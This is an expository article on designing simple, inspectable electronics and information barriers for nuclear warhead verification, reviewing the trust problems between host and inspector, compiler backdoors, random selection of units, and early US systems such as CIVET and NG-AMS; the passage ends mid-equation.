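# Simple, inspectable electronics for verification equipment that both sides can trust

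## Why two rivals cannot simply trust a measuring device

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state presents as a warhead really is one, usually before the state dismantles it under an agreement. The host owns the warhead, and the inspector checks the host's claims about it. Weapons laboratories and universities have built measuring devices for this since the late 1980s, and people who want to verify limits on artificial intelligence now look to that experience for lessons.

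No arms treaty has yet used such a device. Under their agreements, the United States and Russia counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and inferred the number of warheads from them. Inspectors under the START and New START treaties carried radiation detectors, but used them only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, as Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would probably require measuring the warheads themselves.

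In such an inspection, the host might present a closed container in a building on its own territory and declare that it holds a warhead. Radiation detectors next to the container feed a sealed cabinet of electronics. The host's staff run the equipment while the inspector watches. After a few minutes or a few hours, a light turns green for a pass or red for a fail, which is the only result the inspector receives. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the inspector may neither see the detector's data nor touch the system. If anyone opens the cabinet while the warhead is there, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases everything.

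### What the radiation gives away

Radiation measurements of a warhead are secret because they can reveal information about its design. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and each isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) emits them at characteristic energies. A detector that counts the rays and sorts them by energy produces a gamma spectrum. The shape of the spectrum depends on which isotopes are present, how much of each there is and how they are arranged. According to Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, every nuclear-armed state treats those facts as highly sensitive. MacArthur writes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object gives a classified result.

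States worry that data from warhead measurements could help a government or group build a bomb, or a better one, with less work. They also worry that a rival could use the data to model their weapons more precisely, which would weaken their confidence in their own deterrent. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio of explosive yield to mass as one example of what a leak could expose. The UK government (2010) told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would also breach the treaty's obligations.

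How much a single spectrum reveals is debatable. In July 1989 the Soviet government let American physicists place a germanium detector on a missile launch tube of the cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) found uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the data and concluded, in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, that such inspections do not reveal detailed design information. But that was one short measurement from outside a launcher. A treaty would require many measurements under much better conditions, and the owners of the warheads have not been willing to assume that those would be equally harmless.

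Their answer is the information barrier, which MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998) define in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* as the hardware, software and procedures that separate a classified data-collection system from an unclassified display. The procedures matter as much as the electronics. For example, an inspector cannot wear a film badge into the room, because the badge records radiation dose and is therefore a small radiation detector. The power lines need filters and the cabinet needs shielding to stop signals escaping by unplanned routes. Timing can also leak information. Tolk (2007) notes in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that a short counting time would point to a stronger source.

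Even a perfectly built barrier with a single light may give something away. Call the host's secret *X* and the displayed result *Y*. The host would like

$$p(X \mid Y) = p(X),$$

which means that seeing the light does not change what the inspector believes about the secret. Reinhardt and colleagues observe that this equation holds only if the light and the secret are statistically independent, and a light that reports on a warhead will rarely be independent of the warhead's other properties. They simulated a toy case. A genuine object contained a fixed amount of caesium-137 plus a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wanted to hide which. The barrier counted gamma rays in one energy band and showed "valid" if the count rate fell inside an agreed range. With a narrow range, the light revealed very little about the second isotope. With a wider one it could reveal, in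 the worst case, nearly 0.8 bits of a secret that was only one bit long. So the parties have to negotiate exactly what turns the light green.

### Two ways to define a pass

One option is attribute measurement, in which the device tests whether the object has a few agreed properties. A Russian-built system known as AVNG tested three: that plutonium was present, that there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The device measures the actual mass, but only the result of comparing it with the threshold leaves the barrier. According to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the main attraction of this approach is that the parties can check the device with unclassified material and it need not store any secret between inspections. The drawback is that attributes cannot identify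 a particular type of weapon. A plain 3-kilogram lump of plutonium with an isotope ratio below 0.1 would pass all three tests.

Template comparison instead checks whether an object's radiation matches that of a reference object both sides accept as genuine, so nobody has to state a mass or an isotope ratio. The difficulty is finding a reference the inspector can trust. The usual proposal is to pick a warhead at random from deployed missiles while the inspector watches, on the reasoning that a state is unlikely to fill the missiles it depends on with fakes. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, and best suited to checking many items of the same type.

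The template is a weakness because it is a recording of a real warhead's radiation, which makes it secret, and it must be stored between inspections. The inspector cannot take it home. If the host keeps it, the inspector needs some assurance that nobody has replaced it with the recording of a dummy. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that one American system matched warhead components using only 16 numbers, and that further experiments showed a way to do such matching without revealing classified information. That may ease the storage problem, but the inspector would still need to trust the machine that does the matching.

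### Opposite fears about the same box

The host fears that some part in the cabinet might store the spectrum, transmit it, or leak it when something breaks. The inspector fears that the result might be rigged by a feature, usually called a hidden switch, that makes the equipment work correctly during tests and give altered results during real use.

Ordinary testing will not find a hidden switch that was designed to pass the tests. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) planted one in their own equipment as an experiment. Their code acted only on a chosen day of the week, when it counted some gamma rays twice. This could let a host hold back half of the radioactive material and still show a normal-looking signal.

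In certification, the host checks that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to use. In authentication, the inspector checks that the device reports true results and contains no hidden switch. The host worries more about a red light that wrongly accuses it, while the inspector worries more about a green light that wrongly clears a fake.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, consider authentication and certification each fairly straightforward alone. Doing both for one device is difficult because the barrier that keeps secrets from the inspector also blocks most of the evidence the inspector could use to judge the result. The host has the stronger claim on paper, since it demands total confidence and the inspector only "appropriate" confidence, but either side can veto the design. Most treaties are also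 reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position could be treated the same way when it inspects the other country's facility.

### Who touches it last

An examination shows only what a device was like at the time. Suppose both sides have checked the cabinet thoroughly, and the inspector then spends another hour alone with it. The inspector could add a memory chip, which would invalidate the host's certification. If the host had that last hour instead, it could swap in a chip with a hidden switch, which would invalidate the authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron therefore expect both parties to insist on the last private inspection, which only one of them can have.

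Kouzes and Fuller state that the inspector never has the last private access to the equipment before a classified measurement. They also think the host will most likely supply the equipment. A security officer would find this arrangement hard to argue with, because a leaked warhead design cannot be made secret again, whereas an inspector who doubts a result can still refuse to accept it. But it means the inspector must rely on a machine that the host handled last.

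An inspector has less access to the equipment after a measurement than before it. MacArthur and colleagues describe the sequence in a 1998 Los Alamos paper. Before any secret object enters the room, the whole system is unclassified and both parties can test all of it. While the warhead is there, the detector and processor are off limits. They stay off limits after it leaves because they may still hold secret data. MacArthur and colleagues call this mode of operation irreversible. Even the manufacturer's technicians would probably lose access.

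This blocks the most natural remedy, taking the device apart afterwards to look for cheating. Under Tolk's rule, an inspector may pick units at random and send them to a trusted laboratory, but only until the system has measured a sensitive item. After that, the host will not hand over the unit that the inspector would most like to examine. Designers can try to build equipment that retains nothing once the power is off, so that it becomes unclassified again, but according to the 1998 paper, it is doubtful that a completely reversible system is possible. The host would also have to convince itself that nothing remained before releasing the equipment.

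### Thirty years without an accepted system

Laboratories have built devices that work. American researchers showed one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, and Russian scientists demonstrated theirs at Sarov in 2009. Kütt and Glaser nevertheless judged in 2019 that about thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system. To succeed, they write, a system must let the host accept measurements on its classified items and give the inspector high confidence in the outcome, which may require access to the equipment afterwards. They say that nobody has met both conditions at the same time, and they trace this failure to a lack of trust in the electronics.

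That judgement still stands. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, in a later project at Sandia National Laboratories, say the main difficulty that remains is developing a barrier that inspectors can authenticate. Kowitt and colleagues, writing after New START expired in February 2026, report that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another party. Some experts would rather avoid the problem. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) proposes tracking warheads through their logistical records and sensors on the equipment that moves them, and treats any check for the presence of a warhead as optional and highly intrusive.

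Panda and McKeon argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. No treaty has ever required two governments to agree on a warhead-measuring device, which is partly why no accepted device exists. Governments that wanted such a treaty would still have to find a device they could both trust, and current chips offer no good solution. Kowitt and colleagues point out that the integrated circuits in a typical barrier may contain millions of components at a scale of about 50 nanometres, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Neither party can therefore rule out an extra circuit by inspecting such a chip.

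The proposed solution is therefore to make the device so simple that both parties can examine all of it. In 2001, Kouzes and Fuller suggested that designers might prefer an older processor to a newer one full of unnecessary features. Kütt and Glaser went much further and built a barrier using an Apple II computer, whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors.

Kowitt and colleagues built a measuring device without a processor. It sends pulses of neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. A neutron's flight time reveals its energy, and uranium-235 absorbs strongly at particular energies, so a genuine object lowers the count in one window. The electronics consist of about 500 separate parts, mostly common resistors, capacitors and transistors, and only 15 of them carry the raw detector signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam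 prevents the inspector from working out the object's composition from the counts. In a trial, the ratio of the counts in the two windows was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

The test objects were simple uranium plates, far simpler than a warhead, and the team did not work out how a host would certify the circuit board or how an inspector would authenticate the detector, cables and power supply connected to it. Simplicity also does not determine who handles the device last. But it can make a full examination short enough for both parties to carry out together, in the same room, shortly before the measurement, which leaves much less time for anyone to alter the device secretly.

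## How each side examines a device, and which designs make it easier

For years, designers of information barriers concentrated on making the measurements work and protecting the host's secrets, and gave little thought to how an inspector would check the finished equipment. Karpius and Williams, two Los Alamos researchers, write in *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware* that this led to serious practical problems. They therefore drew up rules for designing a plutonium-measuring device, giving authentication the same weight as secrecy from the start.

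Karpius and Williams's paper is undated but is almost certainly from 2009. It cites a journal article from that year, and the middle digits of its report number, LA-UR-09-06225, give the year. A companion paper only 64 places later in the same series, DeSimone, Thron and MacArthur's *Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement System* (2009), is dated October 2009. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that keeps a library of such papers, lists Karpius and Williams's paper as 1999 in *Warhead Confirmation & Radiation Measurements*. The year matters because one of the rules depends on what it cost at the time to take chips and software apart.

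### Before, during and after the measurement

Karpius and Williams assume that both parties have plenty of money and skill, that the host might tamper with the device, and that the host will be alone with it for some time before the measurement. The inspector can then look for tampering at three points.

Before the measurement, the inspector could compare the device with photographs, scan it with eddy currents (small currents that a magnetic field sets up in metal), or query the software and check its replies. Karpius and Williams expect the host to allow only a brief, limited examination, in case the inspector alters the device.

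During the measurement, the information barrier hides nearly everything useful. The inspector can still run a blind test by placing reference sources in the container, some that should pass and some that should fail, without telling the host which ones are inside. This would catch a host secretly controlling the lights, because the host would not know which light to show. It would miss a device that gives a false result only when it detects a particular isotope, if the host knows that none of the reference sources contains that isotope.

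Blind tests are also hard to arrange. In their 2012 paper on simultaneous authentication and certification, MacArthur and colleagues write that suitable sources would contain kilograms of weapons-usable material and would have to stay in the host's building. They find it difficult to imagine how an inspector could put a source in the device without the host knowing which one it was. A pulse generator could feed artificial signals into the electronics instead, but that would leave the detectors untested.

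After the measurement the device no longer has to work, so the inspector can cut it open. Karpius and Williams expect the "lion's share" of the inspector's confidence to come from this stage, because only a destructive examination shows what the device consists of. The host will be reluctant to hand over the unit it used, but they think enough diplomatic pressure might persuade it. Otherwise, the inspector could take home units that are supposedly identical to the one used.

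Karpius and Williams want the examination to happen in the inspector's own country, because a host who watched it would learn the inspector's methods and could design an alteration to evade them. Their first design rule is therefore to make the device compact or build it from small removable modules. Ideally, inspectors would carry the whole device out in a backpack, although Karpius and Williams admit that this is hard with neutron and gamma-ray detectors.

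### Why testing cannot cover even a small device

The next rule is to keep the number of possible states low. A state is everything that the device's memory and registers (the processor's small internal stores) hold at one moment. Karpius and Williams note that a simple circuit may have only a handful of states, so an engineer can draw all of them and the paths between them. They say a desktop computer has "effectively trillions" of states, and its programs can also rewrite one another while running. They conclude that meaningful testing requires hardware and software simple enough to keep the number of states manageable.

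The rule is sound, but the number is far too low, and the error makes full testing look more achievable than it is. Five bytes of memory already have about a trillion states. One kilobyte holds 8,192 bits, which gives

$$2^{8192} \approx 10^{2466}$$

states. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$. Any device that stores a gamma spectrum needs about this much memory. The spectrum in Karpius and Williams's own design has 512 channels, and with two bytes for the count in each channel it fills exactly one kilobyte. No realistic gamma-ray device of this type can be simple enough for anyone to test every state.

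Simplicity lets people read the whole device. Suppose an instruction adds one to a channel whenever a gamma ray of the right energy arrives. Someone who has read that instruction and traced the circuit that carries it out knows what will happen for every possible count without trying them all. Reading is also much better than testing at finding hidden switches. A tester could easily miss the day-of-the-week switch that Li and colleagues planted, but a reader would find an instruction that checks the day and would question why a radiation counter needs it.

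Tests are still useful for finding faults and checking that a unit behaves as documented. Some parts of a device may also be small enough to test completely, such as the circuit that steps from "start" to "count" to "show result".

### Code that people can read

An inspector who reads only a device's source code has not read the code that the device runs. Programmers usually write source code in a language such as C, which people can read fairly easily. A program called a compiler then translates it into machine code, the numbers that the processor acts on, and a linker may add ready-made routines from other suppliers.

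Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how serious this gap can be in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a password of his own that always worked. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong. A reader of the compiler's source could still have found the trick, so Thompson added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it put both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who used the corrupted compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get another corrupted compiler.

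In a warhead inspection, both parties could read the source code together, compile it together, and find that the result matched the device's program bit for bit, but the program could still contain a hidden switch inserted by the compiler. Karpius and Williams therefore want to avoid third-party software tools. Checking the compiler is not enough, because another compiler produced it, and that one would need checking too, as would each one before it.

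David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation later described a partial remedy, diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, and the process always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler exactly. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. This makes compilers easier to trust than Karpius and Williams suggest, but it gives the parties one more thing to check.

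The more direct solution is to read the machine code, which avoids having to trust the compiler. Karpius and Williams call this "fantastically difficult" for ordinary programs. They write that the time needed grows exponentially with complexity, though they give no measurements. A new version of the compiler can also produce quite different machine code from the same source, so the reader has to start again. Their rule is therefore to keep the code short, which also leaves fewer places to hide something.

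Karpius and Williams recommend assembly language, in which the programmer writes out the processor's instructions using short names. Writing this way is slow, so programmers tend to use as few instructions as they can. Most programmers use a program called an assembler to turn the names into numbers, so Karpius and Williams are not quite right that assembly language requires no third-party tools. Thompson said that he could have corrupted an assembler instead, or even the microcode inside a processor, in a passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015). But each line of assembly language normally corresponds to one machine instruction, so a patient person with the processor's manual can check the translation of a short program by hand. That check would not detect corrupted microcode, so the processor needs a separate examination.

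DeSimone and colleagues, from the same laboratory, preferred C. They wanted programmers from both countries to write the software together and take copies home, so that each side could later compare its copy bit by bit with the program in the device. This is a good way to detect a swapped program, but it would not reveal a switch that the compiler inserted before anyone made the copies. They also thought commercial analysis packages should be easy to accept because millions of people use them. But ordinary users would never trigger a switch meant for one type of warhead.

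### Few parts, and none without a purpose

Karpius and Williams apply the same reasoning to circuits. To learn what a chip does, an examiner has to open it, trace its transistors and connections, and redraw the circuit diagram. An examiner who skips this could miss what they call "sneak circuits", additions that change how the device behaves. They expect the effort to rise in proportion to the number of components. That is reasonable if the components are alike, but a modern processor, which may contain millions of transistors, counts as one part just as a resistor does, so a low parts count only helps if the parts are simple.

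Commercial products are hard to inspect because manufacturers design them for many kinds of customer. A verification device may need only a fraction of a product's features, but the inspector has to examine all of them, since a hidden switch could be in an unused one. Much of the design may also be a trade secret. Karpius and Williams learned this from an earlier Los Alamos system built largely from commercial equipment. They based their own design on a portable gamma-ray analyser from the early 1990s and proposed removing every adjustable setting and wiring in the few values that the measurement required.

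This makes the device less flexible. If the two governments later agree on a different threshold, or want to measure another type of weapon, engineers may have to build new hardware and both sides would have to repeat their examination. DeSimone and colleagues complain of a similar problem during development, when an engineer who needs a value outside the planned range may have to unsolder parts.

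The need for accuracy also limits how much designers can simplify the electronics. Germanium detectors are useful because they can distinguish gamma rays of nearly equal energy, and crude electronics can undo that advantage. Designers can try to compensate with a more elaborate analysis program, but then each side has more code to read.

### Whether hardware is still easier to check

The last rule is to prefer hardware to software where either would do the job. Karpius and Williams justify this by cost. They write that many companies took chips apart every day, at reasonable prices, for patent disputes and to study competitors' products. They say almost nobody but computer virus researchers decompiled software by hand, and those researchers worked slowly on short pieces of code. The paper gives no figures for either.

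The comparison was uneven even in 2009, because it was between an industry with specialised equipment and people working without tools. Karpius and Williams had ruled out automatic decompilers as one more piece of third-party software. But an inspector would run a decompiler at home, out of the host's reach, and could compare its output with that of several unrelated decompilers. For a short program, a person could then check the output against the machine code.

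Software has become much easier to read since then. The US National Security Agency released its reverse-engineering program, Ghidra, for free in 2019, though a Russian inspector might reasonably distrust it and use another program. Inspectors can now also use AI models to explain machine code and rewrite it in a readable language. Examining the inside of a chip still requires chemicals and microscopes, and usually destroys the chip.

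Software is also cheaper to check when there are many copies, because once a team has read a program, it can automatically compare every other copy with that one. Dissecting a chip shows only what was in that chip, and the next one could be different. For a program of a few thousand instructions, hardware probably no longer has a cost advantage.

A better argument for the rule does not depend on prices. Software needs a processor to run it, so an inspector who has read the program must still examine the processor and confirm that the memory chip's output matches its contents. A neutron counter made from basic logic chips has no program or processor, and replacing those chips with software would add both.

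Choosing simpler electronics can mean giving up a way to detect tampering. DeSimone and colleagues favoured digitising the detector signals as early as possible and doing the rest in software. If the software recorded the arrival time of every neutron in every detector tube, it could detect an extra signal fed into one cable. Conventional counting electronics merge the tubes' signals and lose that information. However, DeSimone and colleagues calculate that 100 seconds of data at 150,000 counts per second would fill about 100 megabytes, and they planned to collect it on a personal computer. The inspector would therefore have to examine a complete operating system, and the host would have to protect a large secret recording.

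The case for hardware over software is much weaker if the device needs a processor anyway. Karpius and Williams tried and failed to remove floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers, from their plutonium calculation. Following their rule, they chose a processor with special circuits for this arithmetic over a software routine. Today the routine may be easier to check, because both sides could read it instruction by instruction, while the special circuits would make the processor larger and harder to dissect.

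### Designing the device together

These rules make a device easier to examine, but they do not determine who builds it. Usually one party builds it and then has to convince the other to trust it. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectors supply the equipment and the host gets a chance to certify it. With some American prototypes for warhead measurement, the host supplied the equipment, and the inspector got what MacArthur and colleagues describe as an often very constrained chance to authenticate it.

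Their 2012 paper proposes joint development instead. Engineers from both countries agree on the design and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each side keeps an identical reference unit, called a gold copy. Neither side may include a black box, meaning any part or procedure the other does not fully understand. The documents should be detailed enough for an outsider to build the device from them.

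The host and the inspector would agree on most design principles for a device. MacArthur and colleagues list 14, among them simplicity, minimal functionality and fully inspectable parts, and find that ten matter to both sides. Two matter mainly to the host: a fault must not release secrets, and the device must hold no secrets when it is off. The inspector cares more about the other two, keeping unauthorised people out of the equipment and making tampering visible. The host worries less about intruders because the device sits in the host's own guarded building.

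Engineers have tried joint development only in part. The Russian-built AVNG system explored some of the issues, but MacArthur and colleagues do not count it as true joint development. In the 2011 talk *Joint Development*, MacArthur concludes that the method helps most in the design phase and does not directly answer whether the finished system is working. One team can still build something that differs from the design both teams agreed on.

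### Choosing units by lot

Random selection deals with that possibility. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues describe, the host builds or receives several copies of the jointly designed device and certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and one or more to take home and dismantle. The rest go into storage under both parties' seals. The two sides test the measurement unit together and use it to measure the warhead.

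Choosing the units by random draw avoids the dispute over who has the last private access. The host has it, but only before the draw, when the host does not yet know which unit the inspector will use. After the draw, nobody may be alone with that unit. The draw also avoids the problem of secret data left in the equipment, because the units the inspector takes home have never been near a warhead.

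The protection can be calculated. Suppose there are $n$ units and the host has altered $m$ of them. The inspector draws one for the measurement and takes apart $r$ of the others. To succeed, the host needs an altered unit in the measurement and only clean ones among those that the inspector dismantles. The probability is

$$P = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-m}{r}}{\binom{n-1}{r}}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the inspector draws an altered unit for the measurement. The second is the chance that all $r$ dismantled units then come from the $n-m$ clean ones. With ten units, of which the inspector takes four apart, the results are:

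| Altered units | Cheating succeeds | Inspector finds an altered unit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 92.9% | 2.4% |

Altering two units gives the host the best chance of success, but altering one gives nearly the same chance with a much lower risk of exposure.

If the host alters only one of the $n$ units, its chance of success is $1/n$, however many of the other units the inspector takes apart. Dismantling more of them only makes the inspector more likely to find the altered one. Reducing the host's chance to 1% would take at least 100 units, which may be affordable for a small circuit board but not for a large neutron detector. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and wrote in 2012 that its practicalities were not well understood.

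Modular designs help here too, because the inspector can pick each module separately at random. If an alteration only works when two different modules both contain it, and the host has altered one of ten copies of each, the inspector has a 1 in 100 chance of picking both altered copies.

The host can also avoid some of the risk. It knows which unit it altered, so if the inspector draws a clean one for the measurement, the host can present a genuine warhead and pass honestly. The main deterrent is therefore that the inspector might find the alteration when dismantling units at home. In the example with one altered unit, the inspector is four times as likely to dismantle that unit as to use it for the measurement.

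These figures hold only if nothing changes after the draw. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) stresses how hard this is to guarantee for a large machine deep inside the host's country. If the host can break a seal unnoticed and swap the chosen unit, the draw gives no protection. The inspector also has to guard the units it takes home, because the host could escape detection by replacing an altered unit with a clean one on the way.

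The figures are also correct only if taking a unit apart always reveals the alteration. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspector's laboratory cannot detect this kind of alteration at all. Opening more units would not help, because a laboratory that cannot detect the alteration in one unit would miss it in all of them. The host's best plan would be to alter all ten, which would succeed half the time.

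In the 2010 paper, MacArthur and colleagues write that size has become a bigger concern than complexity, because an inspector who can take a small module home has time to examine it even if it is complicated. That is true only if laboratory staff can eventually understand everything in the module, which may not be possible for a chip with millions of tiny transistors, however much time they have.

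## Early systems built on personal-computer parts

By the time Karpius and Williams wrote down their rules, American weapons laboratories had spent about twenty years designing and building warhead-measuring devices, mostly from personal-computer parts. Several measured real warheads or warhead components. Each contained something an inspector could not easily check.

### CIVET and its four memory cards

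The earliest design came from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, began with an imaginary inspector who could look at everything but report only yes or no, and who would then lose all memory of the visit. A computer that kept no data could take this inspector's place. Sastre suggested a nearly obsolete clone of IBM's AT personal computer, because such an old and common machine probably had no trade secrets left in it. It would have no hard disk, perhaps no clock battery, and floppy drives that could read disks but not write to them.

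The host would control the machine before the inspection, and the inspector would take it home afterwards and dismantle it. Sastre chose this order because a leak cannot be undone, whereas discovering cheating a few days late is acceptable. This resolves the dispute over last access well, provided the host believes that the machine retains nothing without power. Sastre also argued that the hardware could not override the software because the system had no read-only memory. He was wrong about the machine he proposed, an AT copy, which cannot start without its BIOS. The BIOS is a program in a read-only chip that runs before anything on the floppy disk, and checking the disks would not reveal a switch hidden there.

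The version that Brookhaven built in the early 1990s had no BIOS and no operating system. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a custom circuit board with an Intel 80186 processor. The processor's complete specification was open to inspection, including the pattern of metal connections on the chip. Four removable cards contained all the memory. One held the program, one the host's secret template and one the working data. The inspector supplied the fourth, which held a short check code for every 16-bit word of the program. The board compared each word with its check code before running it and stopped if they did not match. The inspector's card also held the data for unscrambling the template, so the device could read the template only with both parties' cards in place.

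This check gave the inspector some control over a machine in the host's hands, but it was weak by modern standards. The codes were at most eight bits long, so on average at least 256 different program words shared each code. A host who knew the formula could try to build a hidden switch from altered words that still passed the check.

Brookhaven bought the germanium detector, its high-voltage supply, the amplifier and the converter that digitised the pulses, and considered them fairly easy to authenticate. The board contained several programmable chips, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose uniform logic blocks form a circuit set by a configuration that the program loads. A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied the design and praised its simple hardware, its documentation and the absence of an operating system. The team was less satisfied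 with the software, which Brookhaven had built with Microsoft compilers and a commercial package that imitated parts of DOS, the standard operating system for personal computers at the time. It had no description of the compilers or the package. It also wanted to search further for "bookmarks", a literal translation of a Russian word that can also mean a planted bug.

American officials used CIVET to verify warheads and components in their own exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999). CIVET's successors measured more properties, but most of these later systems were harder to inspect.

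### Five computers in a shielded cabinet

In 2000, American researchers showed Russian officials the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB) at Los Alamos. It tested six attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether its isotope ratio was below 0.1, whether there was more than 500 grams of it, how long ago it had been chemically purified, whether it was free of oxide, and whether it was symmetrical.

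No single detector could make all these measurements. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) describes two germanium detectors and a neutron multiplicity counter, a box of detector tubes that surrounds the object and counts neutrons arriving singly, in pairs and in threes. A nucleus that splits spontaneously can release several neutrons at once, so the pairs and threes indicate how much plutonium-240 is present. A computer must combine that figure with the isotope ratio from a germanium detector to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

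Four small computers therefore analysed the detector data, and a fifth combined their results and compared them with the thresholds. All five ran DOS on PC-104 boards, which are small, stackable versions of personal-computer hardware. Each measurement had its own computer, so engineers could test each one separately. The fifth computer sent its pass or fail results out of the cabinet through simple circuits, which let each result change only once per measurement, and then along optical fibres to red and green lights.

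A security watchdog made only of relays, with no chips or software, controlled the power. Opening a cabinet door cut the power to everything else, which cleared the computers' working memory. The power came back after about 20 seconds, but only if no classified object was present. The inspector could then measure unclassified samples with the door open and see the raw data.

The watchdog had no data connection to the computers, so their programs could not use it to detect whether the object was classified. MacArthur thought this gave some assurance that the programs would work the same way for classified and unclassified objects. The assurance is limited because the programs received the object's radiation data, which a hidden switch could use to recognise a warhead component.

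*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that, in the demonstration on 16 August 2000, the system confirmed the declared properties of a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, without releasing classified information. The six tests took about an hour, and the American facility had certified the system (White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*).

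The developers achieved much less on their second aim, which was to convince the Russians that an inspector could fully authenticate such a device. The designers had disabled the unneeded functions of the commercial computer boards but left the circuits in place, so an inspector would still have had to examine them. The electronics that collected the detector data were commercial too. The Russian team that studied CIVET objected to two American prototypes that used such electronics, because the electronics contained many logic and memory parts that somebody would have to check. A later paper from Los Alamos itself, *Advances in Information Barrier Design* (Williams, Frame and colleagues, 2005), said that the demonstration had made "only superficial attempts" at building inspectors' confidence.

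### A simple barrier behind a Windows computer

Williams and colleagues still favored commercial data-collection electronics and analysis programs for the next device. They reasoned that these would be complicated whoever made them, so it was better to buy versions that both parties probably knew already. An inspector would also have less reason to distrust a product sold around the world than one the host had made specially. Only the barrier would be custom-made, and it would be as simple as possible.

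Between 2005 and 2008 the Americans built the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, or NG-AMS, on this plan. A germanium detector and a small neutron counter fed one computer running Windows XP Embedded. The computer used commercial analysis programs, which the developers automated with a script that imitated a person's keystrokes and mouse movements. The software came on a CD-ROM and took up about 400 megabytes. Each computer in the AMS/IB had run from a software image about the size of a floppy disk, so an inspector had nearly 300 times as much software to check on the single NG-AMS computer.

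An Intel 8051 microcontroller was connected behind the Windows computer, replacing the fifth computer of the older system. The 8051 is a small 8-bit processor with memory and input and output circuits on the same chip. Williams and colleagues chose it because many engineers already understood it, and they expected that any of these engineers could quickly work out what its short program did.

The 8051, the simplest part of the device, mainly helped the host by making it easier to show that secrets could not get out. It did little to show the inspector that the result was true, because its outputs depended only on the control panel and the latest messages from the Windows computer. If a hidden switch in Windows changed a fail into a pass, the 8051 would still turn on the green light. The inspector therefore still had to trust everything upstream of the 8051.

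The argument about independent suppliers was also weaker than it seemed. White notes that an outside company sold both analysis programs, but Los Alamos had originally written them. A Russian inspector visiting an American site would have relied on software from one of the host's own weapons laboratories. White concludes that using commercial products made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

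One improvement in NG-AMS removed the battery-powered clock that computers usually use to keep time. A battery inside a sealed device could also power a hidden memory. The team instead attached two weak gamma-ray sources to the germanium detector, one long-lived and one short-lived. The short-lived source fades faster, so comparing the two shows how much time has passed.

### One detector for a whole warhead

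Sandia National Laboratories wanted a portable, battery-powered device that could measure complete weapons. This ruled out a neutron multiplicity counter, because one large enough to surround a warhead would be bulky and expensive. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System* (Mitchell and Tolk, 2000) describes TRADS, which had a single germanium detector on a cart. It stood a metre from the weapon, counted for ten minutes and tested the mass and isotope ratio of the plutonium.

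Estimating mass from gamma rays alone is difficult because any material in the way absorbs some of them. For gamma rays of energy $E$ that pass through a layer of shielding, the intensity that comes out is

$$I = I_0\,e^{-\mu(E,Z)\,\rho\ell},$$

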